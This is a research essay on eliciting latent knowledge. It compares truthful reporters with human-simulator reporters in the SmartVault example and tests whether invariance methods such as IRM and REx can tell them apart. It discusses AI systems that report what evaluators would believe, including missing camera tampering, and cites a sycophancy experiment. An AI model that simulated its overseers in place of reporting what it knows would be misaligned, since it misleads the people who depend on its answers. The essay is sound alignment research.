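# Can Invariance Across Environments Separate Truthful Reporters from Human Simulators?

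## Two reporters that fit the same training data

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its name and its standard example. The problem is hard because people can reward a model only on questions whose answers they can judge, and on those questions a model that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that works out what a person would think. Their answers differ later, on questions people cannot settle themselves.

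### The SmartVault

The standard example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera, but the building's defences are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's main part is a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. Another model learns to imitate people's ratings of the forecast videos. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast video this second model rates highly, and carries it out.

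This search cannot distinguish a plan that keeps the diamond safe from one that only makes the footage look right. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and its forecast video would look just as reassuring. More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat many sensors at once, and partly because the owner would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

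Christiano and colleagues' alternative starts from the information the predictor must contain. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has tampered with it. Its computation must then account for the tampering, or the forecast would have been wrong. In this loose sense, the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone. They described informal signs of knowledge but did not define it formally. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking improves the model's predictions.

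### Attaching a reporter

The reporter is the component that answers questions about this knowledge, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" It shares most of its machinery with the predictor. The network first computes an internal state that represents what is happening. From that state, one output head produces the video and a second head, the reporter, produces the answers.

Training the reporter requires examples with answers attached. The simplest strategy in the 2021 report draws them from scenes that people can follow completely, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough to see. A person watches the video, looks over the actions and answers the question, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the person's. The designers hope the reporter will keep answering correctly in scenes that nobody can follow. This is plausible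 because the predictor already models the scene, and putting that model into words may be the most natural way to answer.

The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains why one would train a predictor rather than train a model directly on questions and answers. A model that learns only from questions people can answer has no way to learn to answer harder ones. The predictor learns from sensor data, which nobody has to label, so it can acquire knowledge that its makers lack. The reporter is useful only if it draws on that knowledge.

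### Translating and simulating

To show how a reporter could fail to do so, Christiano and colleagues imagined that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which depend on which. It also specifies the probability of each node's value given the values of the nodes that point to it. Once some nodes' values are known, the net determines the probability of every combination of values for the others.

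The predictor takes the first part of the video and the sequence of actions as given, infers the state of all its other nodes, and uses them to predict the second part of the video. The person has a different net, with nodes for familiar things like robbers and diamonds. The person sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the state of those nodes, and uses the relevant ones to answer the question.

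A direct translator converts the predictor's net into the human's. For each human node, it applies a function to the relevant predictor nodes, then answers from the human nodes as the person would. In the report's simple example, the person has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the human node to match. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not say in general what these functions should be, or even why they should exist. A separate difficulty, which they called ontology mismatch, arises when the predictor's concepts have no simple match to human ones.

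A human simulator reads only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs the person's inference on them, and reports the conclusion the person would reach. It ignores the predictor's other nodes, including any that record the tampering.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a human simulator is a reporter that reasons for itself, much as a person would, instead of looking the answer up in the predictor. On this account, it needs no desire to please its audience, though its name can suggest one, and it struggles with hard questions because it lacks the ability to answer them.

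Here is how the two answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in three scenes.

| Scene | What the camera shows | What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest case | The diamond on its pedestal | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | A robber carrying the diamond off | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| Hidden theft | The diamond on its pedestal | The diamond is gone and a screen covers the camera | No | Yes |

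The honest case and the hidden theft look identical on camera, so a reporter that depends only on the footage must give the same answer in both. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest for proposed solutions, uses such a pair of worlds to show how the two reporters differ.

### Why the training loss is equal

A reporter's training loss measures how far its answers are from the labels, averaged over the examples. This loss cannot distinguish the two reporters. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state in a scene, and *v* the video and actions that a person sees. The direct translator answers from *f*(*z*), where *f* converts the predictor's nodes into human ones. The human simulator answers from *g*(*v*), where *g* is the inference a person makes from the footage. The label also comes from *g*(*v*), because a person watched the footage and answered.

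The simulator matches every label by construction. The translator matches a label whenever *f*(*z*) and *g*(*v*) lead to the same answer, which they do if the predictor and the person are both right about the scene. If the training set contains only such scenes, the two reporters give the same answers on all of it and have the same loss. Labelling errors would give the simulator the lower loss, since it copies a person's mistakes and the translator does not. Adding more scenes of the same sort would not separate the reporters. The hidden theft would, but a person labelling it from the footage would wrongly write "Yes".

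Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They modelled training with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect with extra nodes for a system's decisions and its reward. In one example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" are both optimal on the training data, but they give different answers on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem covers any evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy does not distinguish between the systems that perform optimally under the training conditions, it may produce the one that simulates the evaluator.

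The word "may" matters because Friedl and colleagues proved that honesty is not guaranteed, without establishing how often training would go wrong. The premise of indifference matters just as much, because the theorem does not cover a strategy that favors one reporter on some further ground. They also assumed that the model and its developers share one set of variables, which excludes ontology mismatch.

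Their paper distinguishes truthful answers, which match the world, from honest answers, which give what the system itself considers most probable. This distinction is not clear in the SmartVault story. A direct translator is honest in this sense, but it is truthful only where the predictor has the facts right. If a thief fools the predictor too, no reporter can recover the truth from the predictor.

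Choosing between the reporters therefore requires something other than fit to the labels. Christiano and colleagues considered richer training data and regularizers, which are penalties added to the loss for features such as complexity, but they found a way for each proposal to fail.

### One counterexample is enough

They describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a situation in which it might go wrong, and the builder says what a good reporter would do there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. Unless the builder can show that this story is implausible, the strategy counts as a failure, however well it might do in other situations.

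The breaker's bad answer must be plainly wrong, and the model must have the knowledge to understand the question and answer it correctly. Christiano and colleagues also set aside contrived reporters, such as one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022 and then says "banana", arguing that realistic regularization would deal with them. But the breaker need not show that a situation is likely. The 2021 report concedes that real predictors will be far messier than Bayes nets, but a strategy that fails for a Bayes net still loses, because a predictor could work at least partly like one.

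The standard is this strict because of a worry that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. Successful experiments do not show that a strategy is safe in the sense the report wanted, though a counterexample on paper does not show that a failure is common either.

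### Probes and AUROC

Experiments on these questions mostly use language models, where the same ambiguity arises without a vault. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses the two reporters to describe models that tell evaluators what they want to hear. In its test, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model said whether it was correct, with training that partly rewarded agreement. After ordinary training on that reward, the model called 47.9 percent of wrong sums right (the false-positive rate). The researchers then trained with a description of the evaluator's suggestibility in each prompt. When they afterwards described a strict evaluator that the model had not encountered in training, the rate fell to 21.6 percent on average, although the model kept agreeing in three of the nine training runs.

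That experiment looked at the model's output, but much other work reads its internal state, usually with a probe. A probe is a small, typically linear classifier that turns the activations (the numbers passing through the network) at one layer into a single score for one property, such as whether a statement is true. It is about the simplest reporter one could build, and it has the same problem as other reporters. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is Bob. Because the model's output on Alice's prompts matches the correct answer, a probe trained only on those prompts might learn to detect either the correct answer or what the model is about to output.

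The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Teaching material from the Albert Einstein College of Medicine explains it by pairing every patient who has a disease with every patient who does not, then counting how often the sick one has the higher predicted risk. For a truth probe, each pair has a true statement and a false one. If the probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe ranks false statements above true ones more often than not. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, Mallen and colleagues read an AUROC near 0 as a sign that a probe was following Bob's errors. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to tell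 whether one cut-off between "true" and "false" would work in every setting.

### The hope of a stable relation

An example in the contest results suggests a way to tell the reporters apart. A thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The thief raises it faster at each attempt, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, and the direct translator answers "No" to both. The Alignment Research Center points out that the human simulator abruptly changes its answer at the tenth.

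The link between appearance and fact changed between those attempts. Footage of a diamond is excellent evidence of a diamond while the camera works, but worthless once a screen covers the lens. The translator relies instead on whatever in the predictor represents the diamond itself, and the link between that representation and the diamond should hold when circumstances change.

Machine learning already had methods based on a similar idea. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) considered a learner with several datasets that exemplify the same concept but carry different biases. They proposed learning what is common to all the datasets and ignoring how they differ. Researchers have tried related ideas on latent knowledge. For example, a team at EleutherAI built a probe designed to give the same score to a statement and its paraphrases.

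For the SmartVault, the proposal would be to gather scenes under varied conditions, treat each set of conditions as an environment, and require the reporter's concepts to relate to the world in the same way in all of them. A reporter that relied on the footage would need one rule for a vault with a working camera and another for a vault with a screen in front of the lens. The hope is that requiring a single rule during training would exclude that reporter.

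## What it means for a prediction to be invariant across environments

Researchers have precisely defined a stable relation in at least four ways, and these definitions do not always select the same rule. Anyone who wants a reporter to be "invariant" therefore has to say which definition they mean.

The setup is much the same for all of them. Each environment *e* has the same features *X* and label *Y*, but their distribution can differ between environments. A predictor *f* guesses the label from the features, and its risk *R*ₑ(*f*) is its average error in environment *e*. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data from all the environments and minimizes the average error on the pool.

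Pooling data from different environments discards information about how correlations vary between them. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture behind 80 percent of the cows in one and 90 percent in the other. Grass is good evidence of a cow in both countries, so a model trained with ERM may rely on it. But the correlation differs in strength between the countries, which suggests that grass is not part of what makes something a cow.

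### A cause and an effect of the same label

A small regression problem from the same paper shows why invariance matters. The feature *X*₁ is a random number with mean zero and variance *s*. The label *Y* is *X*₁ plus independent noise, also of variance *s*. The feature *X*₂ is *Y* plus independent noise of variance 1. So *X*₁ causes the label, and *X*₂ is an effect of it. The environments differ in the value of *s*, which is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other.

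Suppose we predict *Y* by multiplying one feature by a constant. The constant that minimizes the mean squared error is the feature's covariance with *Y* divided by the feature's variance. For *X*₁, both quantities are *s*, so the constant is 1 in every environment. For *X*₂, the covariance is 2*s* and the variance is 2*s* + 1, so the constant is 2*s*/(2*s* + 1), which is 0.67 in one environment and 0.89 in the other.

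| Features used | Best coefficients, *s* = 1 | Best coefficients, *s* = 4 | Error, *s* = 1 | Error, *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| *X*₂ only | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The effect, *X*₂, predicts the label better than the cause, *X*₁, in both environments, so ERM relies heavily on *X*₂. With equal amounts of data from each environment, ERM would predict the label as roughly 0.29*X*₁ + 0.71*X*₂. This works until the way *X*₂ is generated changes. If a new environment fixed *X*₂ at a million, the prediction would be wrong by about 700,000, while predicting that the label equals *X*₁ would work as well as before.

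The coefficient on *X*₁ is stable because it describes the step that produces *Y*, and the environments change only the noise in that step. Predicting *Y* from *X*₂ means reasoning from effect to cause. A high *X*₂ could come from a high *Y* or from high noise, and how likely each is depends on how much *Y* varies, which differs across environments.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. Suppose a disease damages blood vessels in the eye, and 90 percent of sick people and 10 percent of healthy people have this damage. At a clinic where half the patients are sick, 90 percent of those with damage have the disease. At a clinic where a tenth are sick, only 50 percent do. The damage predicts the disease differently at the two clinics, even though the disease affects the eye in the same way at both.

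A feature can be correlated with the label without being its cause or effect, like the grass behind the cow. That correlation depends on a third factor, such as where photographers go, which can also change. Effects and correlates of this kind can still give stable predictions if the relevant quantities happen to stay the same across environments. Direct causes are safer because their predictions stay stable as long as nothing interferes with how the label is produced.

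### The same distribution of labels

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this property of causes into a method called invariant causal prediction. They call for a set of features *S* such that, among cases with the same values of those features, the label has the same distribution in every environment:

*P*ₑ(*Y* | *X*ₛ) = *P*ₑ′(*Y* | *X*ₛ) for every pair of environments *e* and *e*′.

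Here *X*ₛ stands for the features in the set *S*. Peters and colleagues proved that the direct causes of *Y* meet this condition in a linear structural equation model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. The proof assumes that no environment intervenes on *Y*. Indirect causes alone may not meet the condition, since an environment can alter a variable between them and *Y*.

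The method tests every possible set of features for invariance and returns only the features that appear in all the sets that pass. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5 percent of the time, the result will include a false cause at most 5 percent of the time. In one example, which used data from gene knockout experiments, one gene's activity varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty set of features failed the test. Once a second gene's activity was taken into account, the remaining difference was no longer significant, which made the second gene a plausible cause. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so even the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes.

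Reporting only the shared features is necessary because many sets can be invariant. Patel (2026) showed in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, with suitably varied environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the label and none of its direct or indirect effects. Adding an irrelevant variable to the causes leaves the set invariant, so invariance can rule out effects without identifying a single set of features. Patel also notes that the comparison is meaningful only for feature values that occur in all the environments.

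In the regression problem, *X*₁ fails this requirement. The noise in *Y* has variance *s*, so the labels for a given value of *X*₁ are more spread out when *s* is 4. No set of features passes, because changing the noise in *Y* counts as interfering with the label. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, address cases where the process that generates the label changes. They divide the label's conditional distribution into one component that does not depend on the environment and another that does not depend on the label. When this division is possible, they can estimate the distribution in a new environment from that environment's unlabeled features and the labeled training data.

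### One classifier that is best everywhere

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) has a weaker requirement. It divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns those features into a prediction. The representation meets the requirement if the same *w* achieves the lowest error possible for any classifier using those features in every environment.

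If *w* can be any function, this means that for squared error, and for the cross-entropy loss common in classification, the average label for given features must be the same in every environment, though the spread around that average may differ. *X*₁ therefore passes, since the best coefficient on it is always 1. With a yes-or-no label, such as the answer to the diamond question, the average is the probability of "yes", so if the average is the same in every environment, the whole distribution is too.

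IRM also does not need a list of meaningful variables to choose from. An image arrives as pixels, and it makes little sense to ask which pixels cause the label. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted training to find suitable features by itself, and wrote the problem as follows:

Minimize Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,

subject to *w* ∈ arg min over *w̄* of *R*ₑ(*w̄* ∘ Φ), for every training environment *e*.

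Σₑ means a sum over the training environments, and *w* ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then *w*. In the second line, *w̄* ranges over all possible classifiers, and "arg min" is the set of those with the lowest error in environment *e*. The constraint requires *w* to belong to that set in every environment. The sum in the first line is needed because a useless representation can satisfy the constraint. In the regression problem, the label averages zero in both environments, so a representation that outputs zero for every input satisfies the constraint.

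This is a bilevel problem: checking the constraint means solving another minimization for each environment, inside the main one. That is impractical for a neural network, so the paper also offers an approximation called IRMv1. It starts from the observation that doubling Φ and halving a linear *w* leaves every prediction unchanged. One can therefore fix *w* at the number 1 and let Φ produce the whole prediction:

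Minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇*w* *R*ₑ(*w* · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at *w* = 1.

The gradient ∇*w* is the rate at which the error in environment *e* changes when every prediction is multiplied by a number *w* near 1. If the gradient is zero, no slight rescaling would help in that environment. If it is not zero, scaling the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error, so the fixed classifier is not optimal there. Squaring the gradient makes the penalty positive whether scaling up or down would help. The number λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. When λ = 0, only the sum of the errors remains, as in ordinary training.

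In the regression problem, the causal rule *Ŷ* = *X*₁ has errors of 1 and 4 and a gradient of zero in both environments, for a total of 5. The rule *Ŷ* = *X*₂ has an error of 1 and a gradient of 2 in each, for a total of 2 + 8λ. The causal rule therefore has the lower total when λ exceeds 3/8. The only other linear rule with no penalty in either environment is *Ŷ* = 0, which has twice the error, so IRMv1 works here when λ is large. However, IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling a prediction would reduce its error, and Patel cites work showing that it need not capture the intended invariance.

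### Equal error

Risk extrapolation, or REx, compares the errors themselves. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed training for a predictor whose risk is equal in all environments. Their simpler version, V-REx, is:

Minimize over *f*: Σₑ *R*ₑ(*f*) + β · Var(*R*₁(*f*), …, *R*ₘ(*f*)).

Here *m* is the number of training environments, Var is the variance of their *m* risks, and β sets how strongly training pushes the risks together. Another version, MM-REx, minimizes the worst weighted sum of the risks, where the weights add up to one and some may be negative. Negative weights allow the extrapolation that REx is named for. With two environments, for instance, 2*R*₁ − *R*₂ estimates the risk in an environment that differs from the second in the same way as the first does, but twice as much.

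The reason for requiring equal errors is that a predictor relying on an unstable relation will do better where the relation is strong than where it is weak. But errors can also differ because some environments are noisier. In the regression problem, the causal rule has errors of 1 and 4, so it fails the requirement. The rule *Ŷ* = *X*₂ passes because its error is the noise in *X*₂, which has variance 1 in both environments. No other weighted sum of *X*₁ and *X*₂ has equal errors. So on the same data, IRM leads to a rule that uses the label's cause, while the equal-error requirement leads to one that uses its effect.

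Krueger and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. Their proofs that equal risk recovers the causes assume that the label is equally predictable for all inputs. When they tested problems in which the noise varied between environments, IRM succeeded and REx performed poorly. REx has an advantage under covariate shift, when the mix of inputs changes. If that is the only change, every predictor is already invariant in IRM's sense, so there is no reason to expect IRM to improve on ERM.

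Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) combine the requirements in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*. They work with linear models and require both the best coefficients and the error to be the same in every environment. Direct causes meet both requirements if the noise in the label has the same distribution in every environment. In the regression problem that distribution changes, and no set of features meets both requirements.

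### Outputs that ignore harmless changes

The remaining requirement, augmentation invariance, compares predictions for two versions of the same input. Let *t* be an alteration that should not affect the answer, such as slightly rotating a photograph. Augmentation invariance requires *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x* and every alteration *t* on some list. It doesn't involve environments, but someone has to write the list. Arjovsky and colleagues write that augmentation enforces invariances people already know, while IRM is meant to discover unknown ones.

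In the regression problem, the outcome depends on what the designer believes. A designer who knows that *X*₂ comes after the label can require the output to stay the same when *X*₂ changes, so the predictor can use only *X*₁. If the designer wrongly believes that *X*₁ is irrelevant and requires invariance to it instead, the predictor will use *X*₂.

In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) explain when this approach is justified. They discuss a system that screened patients for diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance differed between clinics, for possible reasons that included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. They call something like lighting a spurious factor because it affects the photograph and can be correlated with the disease without causing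 it. For example, staff might leave the lights on for patients with poor sight.

Ideally, a model's prediction would have been the same if the spurious factor had taken any other value. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls this property counterfactual invariance. Wang and Veitch proved that data augmentation can achieve it, whatever the causal structure, if the alterations cover every value of the spurious factor and change nothing else that matters. Training the model to give the same output for the original and altered examples then produces the most accurate predictor with this property. In practice, people rarely know all the spurious factors, and an alteration that looks harmless may change something else that matters. For example, changing the color of a bird in a photograph can turn it into a different species.

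### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of these ideas is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. The digit's shape therefore predicts the final label correctly 75 percent of the time in every environment.

They then colored each image red or green according to its final label, with some random exceptions. Color agrees with the label in 80 percent of cases in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and only 10 percent in the test environment. Color is therefore the better guide during training, and the only sign that it is unreliable is that its agreement with the label differs between the two training environments.

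These are the accuracies from the 2019 paper, averaged over ten runs where the researchers trained a model:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on uncolored images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM scored far below chance on the test because it relied mostly on color. IRM was less accurate than ERM in training, but its test accuracy came within about six points of a model with no access to color. This was good evidence that a modest difference between two environments can reveal a spurious feature, at least when the designers have made another feature perfectly stable.

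Krueger and colleagues replaced IRM's penalty with the V-REx penalty, kept the other settings, and reported 68.7 percent accuracy on the test environment, although they note that some results in their table came from tuning on the test set. The score is similar to IRM's, which makes sense because shape predicts the wrong label a quarter of the time in every environment. A predictor based on shape therefore has the same error in every environment, and the same classifier is best in all of them. Colored MNIST lacks the uneven noise that made these two requirements conflict in the regression problem.

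### How the causal structure decides

Wang and Veitch asked which requirement suits which problem. They considered environments that share causal relations and differ only in how strongly a spurious factor correlates with the label. They proved that such problems come in three kinds and worked out, for each kind, what stays the same across environments when a representation does not respond to the spurious factor.

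| Causal structure | Example | What is the same in every environment |
|---|---|---|
| The input contains both causes and effects of the label | Predicting a disease from many medical tests | The label's distribution, given the representation |
| The label causes the input | Detecting eye disease from a photograph | The representation's distribution, given the label |
| A hidden factor influences both the label and the style of the input | Predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful | The representation's distribution |

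Invariant causal prediction and IRM fit the medical tests but not the eye photographs. As the earlier clinic example shows, vessel damage is equally common among sick patients everywhere, but the chance that a patient with damage is sick depends on how common the disease is. For the reviews, a stable predictor may not exist even after training removes the spurious factor, because the hidden factor can change how the text relates to the label.

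Enforcing the wrong invariance requirement can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. Wang and Veitch showed this with a simplified version of Colored MNIST in which "shape" and "color" each take the value +1 or −1. As in the original, shape agreed with the label 75 percent of the time in every environment, while the reliability of color varied. They generated the shape from the label and varied the share of −1 labels across training environments from 10 to 90 percent. IRM then failed to discard color. When the shape was +1, the model's prediction changed with the color. Reweighting the examples so that the label proportions were the same in every environment fixed this, and the model reached the best possible test accuracy of 75 percent.

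They then reversed one arrow in the causal graph, generating the label from the shape, and varied how common each shape was. The labels were again unbalanced, but this time plain IRM reached the best possible accuracy. Reweighting destroyed the stable relation between shape and label, and the model trained with it gave the same uninformative output for every input.

Wang and Veitch describe the original Colored MNIST as a case where the label causes the input, even though its designers computed the label from the digit. Their analysis explains why this did not matter in 2019. In their simplified version, when both labels are equally common in every environment, the data fit either causal direction and the two versions of IRM lead to the same predictor. Once the balance shifts, choosing between them requires knowing the causal direction, and reweighting unbalanced labels out of habit amounts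 to assuming one. Veitch and colleagues likewise concluded that it is essential to know the causal relation between input and label. Applying this to a reporter requires knowing how the answers in its training data were produced.

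## Why the source of the labels decides which reporter is invariant

The reporter's training labels in the SmartVault are a person's judgments of the footage. In such data, the relation between what the person believes and what they write is stable across environments, so requiring invariance would favor the human simulator. If the labels instead recorded what had happened to the diamond, the same requirement would favor the direct translator.

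### The argument in five premises

The case for using invariance to find a truthful reporter can be set out like this:

1. The predictor's internal state encodes what happened.
2. The link between what happened and what people believe varies across environments.
3. The label depends on what happened in the same way in every environment.
4. Training finds a feature whose relation to the label is stable.
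5. Only direct translation relies on such a feature.

If all five are true, training produces a direct translator. This is a reconstruction of the proposal's reasoning, based on work on invariance and on latent knowledge. The worked examples, their arithmetic and the conclusions drawn from them are original to this report. Steps taken from published sources are attributed in the text.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor must represent tampering. This supports the first premise, but more strongly for the tampering than for the theft. Elsewhere they imagine a robber who rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predicted footage is the same whether or not the theft happens. They used this story against a different proposal, but it also exposes a gap in the premise, because a predictor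 trained only on footage doesn't have to represent a fact that never affects the footage. The premise is more likely to hold when the theft leaves a later trace, as when the thief's fake screen eventually rips.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the data. If two sets of scenes differ only in the color of the vault's walls, thieves will probably fool people equally often in both. However many environments the designers use, they need ones where appearances mislead people at different rates.

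### One vault with different labels

Suppose the predictor always knows where the diamond is. The diamond is safe half the time, and otherwise a thief has taken it. The thief hides the theft from the camera with probability 0.2 in environment A and 0.6 in environment B. People believe what the camera shows. In 1,000 scenes from each environment, we would expect:

| What happened | What people believe | Scenes in A | Scenes in B |
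|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Safe | 500 | 500 |
| The thief hid the theft | Safe | 100 | 300 |
| The theft is visible | Stolen | 400 | 200 |

The direct translator answers according to what happened, and the human simulator according to what people believe. To test either one for invariance, we take the scenes where it gives a particular answer and measure how often the label is "safe". It passes if that share is the same in A and B.

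| Source of the labels | Scenes considered | Labeled "safe" in A | Labeled "safe" in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | People believe the diamond is safe | 100% | 100% |
| Human judgment | The diamond is stolen | 20% | 60% |
| Ground truth | People believe the diamond is safe | 83% | 62.5% |
| Ground truth | The diamond is stolen | 0% | 0% |
| Either, with no hidden thefts | People believe the diamond is safe | 100% | 100% |
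| Either, with no hidden thefts | The diamond is stolen | 0% | 0% |

The table leaves out scenes where people believe the diamond is stolen, which never get the label "safe", and scenes where it really is safe, which always do. These labels are the same in both environments, whatever their source.

With human-judged labels, belief predicts the label perfectly in every environment, while how often a theft is labeled safe depends on the environment, so invariance selects the simulator. With ground-truth labels, 500 of the 600 diamonds that people believe safe in A really are safe, but only 500 of 800 in B. Belief now predicts the label less well in B than in A, so invariance selects the translator. If the thief never hides a theft, belief and fact always agree, so both reporters pass and the test can't distinguish them.

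Requiring equal error across environments gives the same results. With human labels, the simulator is never wrong, while the translator disagrees with the labels in 10 percent of scenes in A and 30 percent in B. With ground-truth labels, the translator is never wrong and the simulator has those error rates instead.

Calibration gives another way to see the instability. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 90 percent of the patients it gives a 0.9 chance of having a tumor do have one. The slides *On calibration and out-of-domain generalization* (Shalit, 2022) present a lemma that a yes-or-no classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them, and that an invariant one can be calibrated by adjusting its scores. In the vault, a reporter that relied on belief and learned from the pooled ground-truth labels would give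 a diamond that looks safe a 71 percent chance of being safe. That is too low for A and too high for B, and no single number would be right for both.

### Belief as the cause of the label

The example reflects a general conflict. When people write down what they believe, the following holds in each environment *e*:

*P*ₑ(label is "safe" | diamond is stolen) = *P*ₑ(belief is "safe" | diamond is stolen).

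The second premise of the argument requires the right-hand side to vary between environments, while the third requires the left-hand side to stay the same. When the labels come from human judgment, these premises contradict each other. Scenes that fool people at different rates are supposed to expose the simulator, but they also make the accuracy of the labels vary between environments.

Random recording errors don't remove the conflict. Suppose people accidentally record the opposite of what they believe 5 percent of the time. A stolen diamond then gets the label "safe" 23 percent of the time in environment A and 59 percent of the time in environment B, while the label agrees with belief 95 percent of the time in both environments.

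The diamond affects the footage, the footage affects the person's belief, and the belief produces the label, so the belief is a direct cause of the label and the diamond is only an indirect one. When the thief hides more thefts, the link between the diamond and the footage changes, but people still write down what they believe. Arjovsky and colleagues state that, across all the environments their theory allows, a predictor is invariant exactly when it uses only the label's direct causes. These environments can differ in almost any way, as long as the average label for given values of its direct causes stays the same. Hiding more thefts is therefore a permitted change if belief is the direct cause.

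Their paper comes close to this point in a closing dialogue between two fictional students, though it does not discuss reporters. One student argues that predicting human annotations from pixels is a causal problem, because people produce the labels by looking at the pixels. The other concludes that the relation between image and label is often stable in such problems, which would explain why ordinary training does so well on them. As a contrast, she mentions predicting a tumor biopsy result from an X-ray of the same patient, where nobody produces the result by looking at the X-ray.

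A stable process of human annotation helps someone building an image classifier but causes the problem for someone building a truthful reporter, because the stable process is a person's inference from the footage, and a reporter that reproduces that inference is a human simulator.

In the diagram for ground-truth labels, the state of the diamond determines the label directly and also affects the footage and people's beliefs. Predicting the label from belief means reasoning backward from an effect, as when a doctor infers disease from damaged blood vessels. How strongly a reassuring picture indicates that the diamond is safe depends on how often thieves produce such a picture, and that differs between A and B.

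Yudkowsky traces a similar chain in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. One person puts objects in front of an AI's webcam, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry. The designers want the AI to learn the concept "strawberry", but the button press also depends on the second person's psychology and on the force on the button. Yudkowsky argues that concepts further along this chain should fit the labels better, if the AI is capable enough to understand them. For example, a convincing plastic strawberry would get the button pressed, as would a small robot that runs over and presses it.

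This argument concerns accuracy, whereas the vault example concerns stability across environments, but both favor whatever is closest to the label. They also show that "belief is the direct cause" is a simplification. If the person slips and hits the button by accident, the label no longer follows their belief. If such accidents were common in one environment and rare in another, even the human simulator's relation to the label would be unstable, and only a reporter that modeled the button would pass.

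### Mistakes that would be harmless

The third premise does not require perfect labels. If people called 10 percent of stolen diamonds safe in every environment, however the thief behaved, the relation between fact and label would be weaker but still stable. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) makes a similar formal assumption, that a text can influence the label a person gives it only through its true label, and calls this reasonable when mistakes are random. Hidden thefts violate the assumption because the footage affects the label directly, rather than only through whether the diamond is safe.

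There is good reason to doubt that human mistakes are usually random in this sense. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labeling as a form of measurement and write the error in a label as a sum:

error = difficulty of the item + tendencies of the annotator + noise of the occasion.

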